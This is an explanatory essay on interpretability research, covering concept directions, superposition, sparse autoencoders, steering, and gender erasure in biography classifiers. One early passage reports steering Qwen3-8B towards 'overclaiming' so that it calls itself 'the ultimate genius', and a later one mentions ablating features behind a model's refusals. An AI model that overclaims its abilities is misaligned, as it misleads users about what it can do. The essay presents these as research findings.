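# Can neural networks be interpreted if no single direction stands for one concept?

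## What a concept direction is and what it would mean for one to be pure

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for and how the network uses them. Much of their work relies on the assumption that a concept such as honesty, the French language or female gender corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A researcher can then detect the concept by measuring along that direction, and strengthen or weaken it by shifting the numbers along it.

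In many networks, the directions for different concepts overlap. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear together almost only on men. The directions for the two concepts were nearly the same, and pushing an image generator towards neckties also produced moustaches. How much the overlap matters depends on what the researcher wanted the direction for.

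### Activations and what one can do to them

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, has 36 layers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a vector, meaning a point or an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

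The successive activations for one token form the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on the one token alone. Each block adds a vector to the stream, so a late activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean something by itself, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

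Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that a sentence has the activation (2, 1) and a researcher's candidate direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. To project the activation onto the direction, the researcher multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the products, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The researcher uses this number as a score for how French the sentence is. This kind of measurement is called probing.

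Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) moves the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises the score from 2 to 7. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. Subtracting twice (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.

An interchange intervention replaces the component with the one from another input. If a second sentence has the activation (1, 3), its score is 3. Giving the first sentence that score yields (0.8, −0.6) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8). If the model then treats the first sentence as French to the same degree as the second, the component probably carried the information about French. Ablation and interchange work the same way on a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few directions, such as a plane inside a larger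 space.

The arithmetic is exact only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the change alters the input to every later block. Because the blocks are not linear functions, no simple rule predicts how the vectors they add will change. Researchers therefore have to run an experiment to find out what a push along a direction does to the model's output.

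Researchers usually find a concept's direction by subtracting one average activation from another. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 stories that express a concept and 1,000 matched stories that express its opposite. They averaged the activations over each set and took the difference between the two means as the concept's vector. They did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, and all the stories together cost roughly $500. In one test, a user asked Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than similar systems. The researchers added a vector half as long as a typical activation, pointing away from "intellectual honesty about limits" and towards "overclaiming", and the model wrote "I am the ultimate genius." When they reversed the vector's sign, the model offered to describe its capabilities and limitations.

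### The linear representation hypothesis

All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In the form Elhage and colleagues popularized, the hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, and their directions are W₁, W₂, W₃, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …. Before the idea had this name, researchers had found that in vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

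In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some features do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, several models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can treat any concept without a linear direction as an exception. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers state the claim for a specific model, location in the model, concept and dataset.

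How well a linear probe works can depend on how the concept is defined. One example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. When researchers had the probes separate "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead, accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99%, which showed that the state of the board was linearly readable in those terms.

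The hypothesis does not require the directions to be orthogonal (at right angles to each other), as Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) state explicitly in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Measured directions are not all orthogonal. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between warmth (versus coldness) and empathy (versus indifference). The median cosine between warmth and all the other concepts was 0.163.

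The direction also need not be unique. The subtraction recipe gives a different vector for the same concept when the researcher chooses a different opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors made from only eight stories per side sorted new stories fairly well, but two such vectors made from separate sets of stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9, so the recipe becomes consistent with more data. But a direction that detects a concept well may still be far from the one that more data would have given.

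Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear feature may occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. They also show that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give every feature two vectors. The network adds the representation vector to the activation when the feature is present, and the probe vector recovers the feature's strength. The two vectors may point in different directions, and much of the confusion about purity comes from treating them as one.

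### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than its activation space has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour's direction. The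 network can filter out this overlap as long as few features are active at once.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions this filtering requires. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at the same time. A number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to recover every feature within a fixed error, and the minimum is not much smaller. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, one layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions. Doubling k, though, roughly quadruples the dimensions required. Superposition alone therefore makes readings slightly noisy but still usable in a network whose features are sparse.

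Lack of room probably doesn't fully explain the overlap either. The 1,036 directions that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted would fit at right angles in the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B if the model had nothing else to store. But four dimensions account for half of their combined squared length, and 46 account for 90%. The largest runs roughly from good to bad. Some of the overlap may come from the stories, since a story about a warm person tends to be about an empathetic one too. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlap that saves space from overlap that reflects how concepts are related, which the next section discusses.

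To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes a strength for each direction in a large dictionary, and most of the strengths are zero for any one input. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training typically penalises both the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty keeps the number of nonzero strengths small.

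Each entry is a feature, which in the later cases means a unit that the method found, whether or not it matches a human concept. The best-known example is an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Raising its strength made the model write more about the bridge. The encoder and the decoder hold separate directions for each entry, which Garg and colleagues identify with the probe vector and the representation vector respectively.

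It is unclear how often the dictionary matches what the model itself uses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a reason for hope. If the activations really are sparse combinations of entries from some dictionary, and the inputs cover those combinations richly enough, then any smaller dictionary that still describes every input perfectly must use twice as many entries for some inputs. A preference for fewer entries per input therefore favours the true dictionary. Scherbakov and colleagues are less hopeful about sparse autoencoders in practice, citing a growing number of studies in which the autoencoders missed the model's true features and did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

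### Three meanings of purity

When someone calls a direction pure, they may mean any of three things.

A direction is pure for reading if only one concept can be decoded from the projection onto it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measure this for single directions and for subspaces in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They project the activations onto the subspace, train a classifier to predict a different concept from the projections, and count its mistakes. More mistakes mean a purer subspace.

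A direction is orthogonal if it is at right angles to the directions of all other concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adopts this standard. It treats two features as entangled if their directions are not orthogonal, and holds that only features with orthogonal directions can change independently.

A direction is pure for moving if moving the model's activations along it changes one concept in the model's behaviour and no others. Selectivity is the degree to which an intervention achieves this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) includes this condition in one of its three definitions of linear representation, which requires that adding a vector change the target concept "without changing other concepts".

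A direction can be pure for reading a concept from an activation but work badly for moving the activation to change that concept. Garg and colleagues illustrate their two kinds of vector with two features in a plane, "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on their example, suppose the network adds (1, 0) to the activation for each unit of "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of "happy". A text with two units of "cat" and one of "happy" then has the activation (2.6, 0.8).

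Projecting that activation onto (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the "happy" vector, gives 1.6. If "happy" rises from one unit to three, the activation becomes (3.8, 2.4), but the projection is still 1.6. The projection always equals 0.8 times the amount of "cat", regardless of the amount of "happy", so this direction is perfectly pure for reading.

Steering along this direction by adding (0.8, −0.6) to (2.6, 0.8) gives (3.4, 0.2). The only mixture of the two features that produces this activation is 3.25 units of "cat" and 0.25 of "happy". If the later layers recover both features correctly, steering makes the text more about cats but also much less happy.

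| Direction | What the projection measures | What adding one unit does |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 × cat | cat +1.25, happy −0.75 |
| (1, 0) | cat + 0.6 × happy | cat +1, happy unchanged |

Moving along the direction (1, 0) changes "cat" alone, but a happy text with no cat in it still gets a positive score. So "cat" has one direction that is pure for reading it and another, 37 degrees away, that is pure for changing it. A researcher who uses either one for both will see entanglement. The same gap appears in real models. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that correlational tests of sparse-autoencoder features did not detect the side effects of steering with those features.

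In this example, the two representation vectors are not orthogonal, but a push along (1, 0) still leaves "happy" unchanged. If the same vector were used both to represent a feature and to probe for it, only features with orthogonal vectors could change independently. In general, a feature can change without affecting the others if its representation vector is orthogonal to their probe vectors. Park and colleagues prove a matching result for the last layer of a language model. It covers concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as the language of a text and the gender of the person in it.

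Another weakness of angles as evidence is that they can change without affecting what the model does. Park and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the last layer's vectors and get exactly the same next-word probabilities by adjusting the vectors for the output words to compensate. Such a transformation could turn the 53 degrees between "cat" and "happy" into 90 or 10. They address this by choosing a measure of angle that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. The architecture may allow fewer such transformations elsewhere in a network. Still, a large cosine between two directions does not establish that there are side effects, so it is best treated as a reason to test for them.

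### Reading, explaining and changing

Which kind of purity matters more depends on what someone wants from interpretability. One aim is to read what a model represents, for example whether it represents a sentence as being in French or a request as harmful. A direction that is pure for reading is ideal for this, although a probe shows only that the information is present. Lee and colleagues stress that an intervention is needed to show that the model also uses it. Another aim is to change one thing without changing others, for example to make a model less flattering without making it less polite. This requires a direction that is pure for moving, or an equally selective intervention on more than one direction.

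The aim of predicting and explaining what a model will do lies between the two. An explanation can refer to a whole plane, or to a group of features that act together, so it doesn't need one direction per concept. In the cat example, pushing along (0.8, −0.6) had a side effect, but anyone who knew both representation vectors could have calculated its size in advance. The direction's behaviour was therefore completely explained even though it was impure for moving.

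In that example, two concepts shared two dimensions, so we could find a direction that changed one without changing the other. With more concepts in the same plane, there may be no such direction. The eight cases that follow concern how much we can still read from a network and explain about it when no single direction changes one concept alone, and whether subspaces or groups of features can do what a single direction cannot.

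"Structural entanglement" is a convenient name for that condition, but the term is not standard, and papers use "entanglement" in several ways. In *ICON decomposition*, concept entanglement is a flaw in estimation, where the estimate for a target concept absorbs the contributions of other concepts that occur with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* applies the word to angles between directions, and adds that some entanglement may be inherent in the concepts, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) uses it for a failure during training to keep the representations of distinct concepts separate.

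Here, structural entanglement means that no single direction can be used to read one concept alone, or that none can be used to move one concept alone. I specify which in each case. "Cat" and "happy" do not meet this definition, because a suitable direction exists for reading each concept and for moving it. Beards and neckties may not meet it either. Their estimated directions nearly coincide, but a better pair may exist, and photographs of bearded men without ties might reveal it.

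## Rock, paper, scissors: a small model in which no direction is pure

Ivanov and colleagues give a small example of structural entanglement, with five features in three dimensions: rock, paper and scissors from the hand game, and heads and tails from a coin toss. They chose the numbers by hand rather than training a network to produce them, so the example shows that structural entanglement can occur but not how often it does. Each column below is the vector for one feature and has length 1.

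| | rock | paper | scissors | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coordinate 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| coordinate 2 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coordinate 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The vectors for rock, paper and scissors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Suppose the network uses the same column to write a feature into the activation and to read it back out, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. A feature's readout is then the projection of the activation onto that feature's column. If a player shows rock, the readouts are 1 for rock and −1/2 each for paper and scissors.

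### Why rock cannot change alone

The three hand vectors sum to zero: 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0 in the first coordinate and √3/2 − √3/2 = 0 in the second. Adding a vector to the activation changes each hand's readout by the added vector's projection onto that hand's vector. Since the hand vectors sum to zero, the three changes must too. If rock's readout rises by 1, the changes in paper's and scissors' readouts must add up to −1. The researcher can choose only how to split that change between them. So no direction is pure for moving rock, paper or scissors.

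| Vector added | rock | paper | scissors | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | +1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| paper − rock | −3/2 | +3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The plane is still easy to use. Paper minus rock is (0, −√3, 0). Adding it to the activation for rock changes the first two coordinates from (1/2, √3/2) to (1/2, −√3/2), which are exactly those for paper. The readout for scissors stays at −1/2, and the coin doesn't change.

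If the player has shown scissors, the same vector produces readouts of −2, 1 and 1, which match no hand in the game. A researcher who wants to change the hand with such a vector therefore needs to know the starting hand. Turning the plane clockwise by 120 degrees, however, works from any starting hand. It takes rock to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, so each hand becomes the one that beats it. This single operation describes the game compactly in terms of the whole plane.

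The coin axis is independent of the hand game, because vectors of the form (a, b, 0) don't affect heads or tails and those of the form (0, 0, c) affect nothing else. Heads cannot change without tails changing too, but most people would call the coin one concept with two values, and that concept has a pure direction.

Ivanov and colleagues show how to find the two groups without knowing which column is which. They multiply the matrix by its transpose, which here gives a 3 × 3 matrix with 3/2, 3/2 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix stretches every vector in the hand plane by 3/2 and every vector on the coin axis by 2. Shuffling the original columns doesn't change it, so the groups can be found from its eigenspaces, the sets of vectors stretched by the same factor. The method can't distinguish groups that share a factor, such as two separate triangles in four dimensions,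 which would both have a factor of 3/2.

To see whether trained networks behave this way, the researchers ran 3,200 toy models, each compressing 1,024 features into 16 to 512 dimensions. The models used nearly all of their capacity. The researchers prove that when a model uses all of its capacity, each feature vector lies within a single eigenspace. They have checked this only in toy models.

### When one concept can change alone

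The span of a set of vectors is every vector one can build from them by scaling and adding. In general, there is a vector that changes the readout of one concept and no other if and only if that concept's readout direction lies outside the span of the others.

If a direction lies in the span of the others, it is a mixture of them, as rock is minus paper minus scissors. A push that leaves the others' readouts unchanged therefore leaves its readout unchanged too. If the direction lies outside the span, part of it is at right angles to all the others, and a push along that part changes only that direction's readout. The last-layer result of Park and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concerns pushes of this kind.

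Two concepts can change independently even if their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose the later layers read two concepts along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Adding (0.8, −0.6) changes the first readout by 0.8 and the second by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The directions need to be orthogonal only if we change each concept by pushing along its own readout direction. Adding (1, 0), for example, would also raise the second readout by 0.6.

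The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" used the same numbers, but there (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) were representation vectors, which the network adds to the activation. Applying the span condition to representation vectors shows whether a direction can be pure for reading. In the hand game, the representation and readout vectors are the same, so if each hand could be present at any strength, no projection would recover the strength of rock alone. In an actual game, the player shows exactly one hand, so rock's readout is 1 for rock and −1/2 otherwise. This makes rock easy to detect even though its readout cannot change alone.

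Still, the closer two directions are, the less a selective push of a given length achieves. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. If the later layers read the two concepts along those directions, a push of length 1 that left empathy unchanged would change warmth by only 0.33, so changing warmth by 1 would take a push three times as long. Long pushes can move the activation far from any that occurred in training, where the network's behaviour is hard to predict.

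In a space of d dimensions, at most d readout directions can each lie outside the span of the others. With more features than dimensions, some features must fail this condition, and in the two games all five do.

Unlike orthogonality, the span condition doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear transformation preserves the dimensions of subspaces and how they intersect. If the coin axis leaned towards the hand plane without lying in it, the axis and plane would no longer be orthogonal, but the two games would still be separable.

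### Two reasons for overlap

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental from structural interference. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely come up in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. This interference is incidental, and someone interpreting the network would like to undo it. Structural interference reflects relations in the data. The days of the week may share a plane because their cyclic order matters, and separating them into independent features would discard that order.

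We can't tell from the angles alone which kind of interference we are looking at. The five unrelated features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model formed a regular pentagon, and three unrelated features could form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors. The angles also don't determine which hand beats which, because the triangle's mirror image has the same angles. To tell the two kinds of interference apart, we have to look at the data or at what later layers do with the plane.

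Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, take the data route. They trained small autoencoders on passages from Wikipedia. The input lists which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, and the network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds it. Because the features are the words themselves, the researchers know what the right features are. If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its vector, the network rebuilds word i as

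ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words, bᵢ is a learned constant, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference. In the usual account it is noise, which a negative constant and the ReLU filter out.

When words are correlated, the sum of their contributions can help the network reconstruct them. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together and have overlapping vectors, so the presence of "December" pushes the network towards the right answer for "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network barely reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input, yet in real passages the network accounts for more than half of the variation in whether it occurs. In 81% of the held-out passages that contain "Beatles",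 the surrounding words improve its reconstruction. Making its direction purer by separating it from the surnames of the band would worsen the reconstruction.

Prieto and colleagues explain when a network tends to learn this arrangement. Keeping words apart by filtering requires a vector of about length 1 for each word, so the total squared length is about the number of words. An arrangement that follows the correlations requires a total squared length of only about the number of dimensions. Tight compression and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) should therefore favour it. The experiments matched this prediction. Words clustered by meaning in a model with 200 dimensions, the clusters weakened at 800, and weight decay brought them back.

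Both kinds of overlap can occur in one network. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU. These autoencoders are much simpler than language models, so the proportions may be different in language models.

### Overlap that the data actually uses

Overlap between two features matters little to the reconstruction if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this into a measure they call effective interference:

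I = overlap × co-activation frequency × magnitude.

Overlap is the cosine between the two features' directions. Co-activation frequency is the share of inputs on which both are active, and magnitude is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Multiplying the three gives the effective interference. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 that are both active on 1% of inputs, with a magnitude of 4, have an effective interference of 0.024. Two features with a cosine of only 0.1 that are both active on 30% of inputs, with the same magnitude, have an effective interference of 0.12, five times as much.

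Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and allowed about 40 features to be active per input. During training, the overall overlap between directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. In the most constrained design, training pushed apart only the features that were often active together.

When the encoder's directions could differ from the decoder's, the decoder directions of features that often occurred together overlapped more. The encoder direction for one such feature was still nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other, much as (0.8, −0.6) is exactly perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Exact separation would need a different set of encoder directions for every combination of active features, and a single shared encoder can only approximate all of these sets.

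A positive value of I means that the two contributions reinforce each other in the rebuilt activation. Costa and Tolooshams warn that the sign doesn't show whether the overlap improves the reconstruction or how it affects the model's behaviour.

Effective interference is also limited because it describes only what happens on ordinary inputs. In rock, paper, scissors, a player never shows rock and paper at once, so the effective interference between them is zero. But every push that raises rock's readout must still lower paper's, scissors' or both. Steering creates activations that ordinary inputs may never produce, so low effective interference does not guarantee that steering one concept will leave the others unchanged.

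### Restoring orthogonality with a different inner product

Park and colleagues choose a measure of angle that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other, as language and gender can. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because one word cannot undergo both changes.

An inner product is a rule that combines two vectors into a number, and it defines lengths and angles. A causal inner product gives zero for any two separable concepts, and it also turns readout directions into steering vectors. For the readout directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), one such inner product has a matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying (1, 0) by this matrix gives (1, −0.75), which is 1.25 times the selective push (0.8, −0.6).

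Nobody can list enough of a language model's concepts to calculate the matrix this way, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that knowing a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under that assumption, a suitable matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output-word vectors. The covariance matrix measures how the vectors' coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

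They tested this on 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, and most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The steering vectors also worked. After "Long live the", a small shift from male to female made "Queen" the most likely next word, and a larger one removed "king" from the top five. The relative probabilities of "King" and "king" stayed the same, as they should if the shift doesn't affect capitalization.

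Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the near-orthogonality is not evidence of anything. Two random vectors in n dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying the word vectors by the inverse covariance also spreads them out, which makes them even closer to orthogonal.

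They ran the analysis on cases where it should fail. Words for joy were unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed the same geometry as real ones, and so did untrained word vectors.

Golechha and colleagues also direct this criticism at a second paper by Park's group, which includes a control experiment that partly answers it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories from some of its words and tested it on the others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the pattern disappeared. This is good evidence that the vectors carry meaning, but weaker evidence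 for the orthogonality. Lee and colleagues judge one of the comparisons used to support the orthogonality to be largely trivial in high dimensions.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another, in 17 models and four language pairs. Alignment with the real covariance beat a simpler method in 50.3% of cases. Alignment with a fake covariance, which had the same amounts of variance along randomly chosen axes, beat the simpler method in 51.0%. The particular directions that the theory picks out made no detectable difference.

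They also found that pushes along high-variance directions damaged the fluency of Gemma and Llama models more than pushes along low-variance ones. Multiplying a vector by the inverse covariance shrinks its high-variance part, which may be why Park and colleagues' steering vectors work well, whether or not the concepts are separable.

I think the objection undermines near-zero cosines as evidence, but not the steering results. Researchers still use the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how languages affect one another inside models, treats near-zero values as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. That interpretation needs a comparison with random or nonsensical concepts.

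No choice of inner product makes the vectors for rock, paper and scissors mutually orthogonal. They sum to zero after any linear transformation, and a plane can contain at most two mutually orthogonal directions under any inner product. Park and colleagues' theory doesn't require them to be orthogonal, because the three hands are mutually exclusive and not causally separable.

### Steering when concepts outnumber dimensions

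The same shortage of dimensions can also affect separable concepts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a network that represents three independent switches in two dimensions. No inner product makes all three orthogonal, so they conclude that some overlap is unavoidable and ask how it affects steering.

Under the hypothesis, the change in one input's activation that would make the output express a target concept defines the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over other inputs will usually point partly along this axis and partly sideways, in a plane at right angles to it. In some sectors of that plane, the sideways part reinforces the target concept. In others, competing concepts delay or suppress the target concept.

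Gao and colleagues argue that one can work out the size of the sideways part but not which sectors are favourable, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same change in the activation. In the hand game, for example, adding one unit of rock and removing one of paper gives the same vector as adding two units of rock and one of scissors.

They tested the idea on 100 concepts in two open models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat. At one layer of the Gemma model, shrinking the sideways part made the target concept appear later and kept the text coherent for longer, as the hypothesis predicts. They also checked whether inputs that needed similar changes responded to similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

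That second result fits the hypothesis, but any unmeasured cause of variation would also give a correlation near zero. The claim of unpredictability covers only what one can infer from two vectors, the steering vector and the desired change. Someone who also knew the mixture of concepts in the input might be able to predict the result.

### The argument for explaining with subspaces

The case for explanation without pure directions can now go into steps.

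1. Adding a vector to an activation changes each linear readout by the vector's projection onto the readout direction. If a concept's direction lies in the span of the others, no vector changes that concept alone.
2. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must contain some concepts of this kind, and may contain many.
3. For these concepts, a better estimate of the direction will not remove the side effects of steering.
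4. The side effects follow a rule, however. In the hand game two coordinates fix all three readouts, so anyone who knows the plane can calculate what a push will do.
5. If the readout directions of a group of concepts span a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the span of all the rest, a researcher can change the group's state and leave the rest alone.
6. To explain a behaviour, one needs to know what state the group is in and how the output depends on it. Coordinates on the subspace describe the state, and interventions on them test the dependence.

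An explanation therefore needs coordinates on a space, and any axes that span the space will do, even if none of them stands for a single concept.

Prieto and colleagues studied a small trained network that receives two American cities and reports their relative position, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes almost perfectly recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on. The network answered 97.9% of questions correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% when the researchers kept only the part of the representation that held the coordinates, and fell to 22.4% when they removed that part. Two coordinates explain most of what this network does, without a separate direction for each city.

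In larger networks, the space one needs could be very large. Ivanov and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on how Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model, refuses requests. Changing that behaviour required ablating 2,538 sparse-autoencoder features, and "backup" features became active when others were suppressed. Coordinates on a space of that size may predict the model's behaviour without helping a person understand it.

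The counting limit also applies to groups. A thousand independent planes need 2,000 dimensions, so some groups must overlap in a network that has enough of them. Step 5 then holds only approximately, and how well depends on how often the overlapping groups are active together.

A flexible enough subspace may also fit anything. A subspace as large as the whole activation space carries everything the layer represents, so replacing it always appears to work. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives a subtler example with a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. The paper labels three of the letters "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", then invents further categories within the bleggs. After rescaling by the causal inner product, the geometry fits this hierarchy exactly, as it would fit any other consistent one. A subspace is therefore informative only if it is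 much smaller than the whole space, works on inputs that weren't used to find it, and does better than a subspace found for meaningless labels.

The algebra assumes linear readouts, but real networks are non-linear, which sometimes removes side effects. Suppose a ReLU follows the readouts in the hand game and the activation starts at zero. Adding the rock vector gives readouts of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so only rock changes. If the activation starts at the paper vector instead, adding the rock vector gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 after the ReLU, so paper loses half its strength. Predicting the side effects therefore requires knowing the starting point and the non-linear steps as well as the plane.

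We usually lack that knowledge for a large model. Joschka Braun's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering across 36 behaviour datasets in a LLaMA-2 chat model. Steering was less reliable where examples with and without the behaviour were poorly separated along the steering direction. Braun suggests that a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents those behaviours. If so, a flat subspace with a few more dimensions may not be enough either, because the states could lie on a curved surface within it.

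## Gender and profession in biographies: removing one concept and sparing another

In the hand game, the concepts overlapped because there were too few dimensions, but concepts can also overlap because they occur together in the world. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test case for this, a set of short online biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders, as indicated by the pronouns. The version in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) has 397,340 biographies. Its dietitians split 3,696 to 289 by gender, so you can usually guess a person's gender from knowing they are a dietitian.

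The usual task is to predict the profession. Researchers run each biography through BERT, an early transformer from Google, and train a simple classifier on the activation that BERT computes for a special token at the start of the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers get the profession right for a larger share of one gender than the other, and that this gap follows the gender imbalance in each profession. To reduce such bias, researchers try to remove gender from the activation but keep profession.

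### Removing a concept from the activation

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe an early method, repeated projection, in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict gender, then remove the direction it uses. Several directions each carry part of the information about gender, so a new classifier can often still predict it from what remains. They therefore repeat the procedure until new classifiers fail. Every round removes another dimension, along with anything else that dimension carried. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection based on the groups' average vectors hid gender about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the rest of the space less.

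Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one projection is enough. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same average activation. For the usual loss functions, replacing every activation with its group's average never increases a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time and can only make a constant guess, so it can't do better than a constant guess on the original activations either.

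Many projections make the averages coincide. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It turns an activation x into

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The steps are:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W, which whitens the data. Whitening rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction.
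2. In the whitened space, find the directions that covary with the concept's labels. With two genders there is only one, the whitened difference between the two averages.
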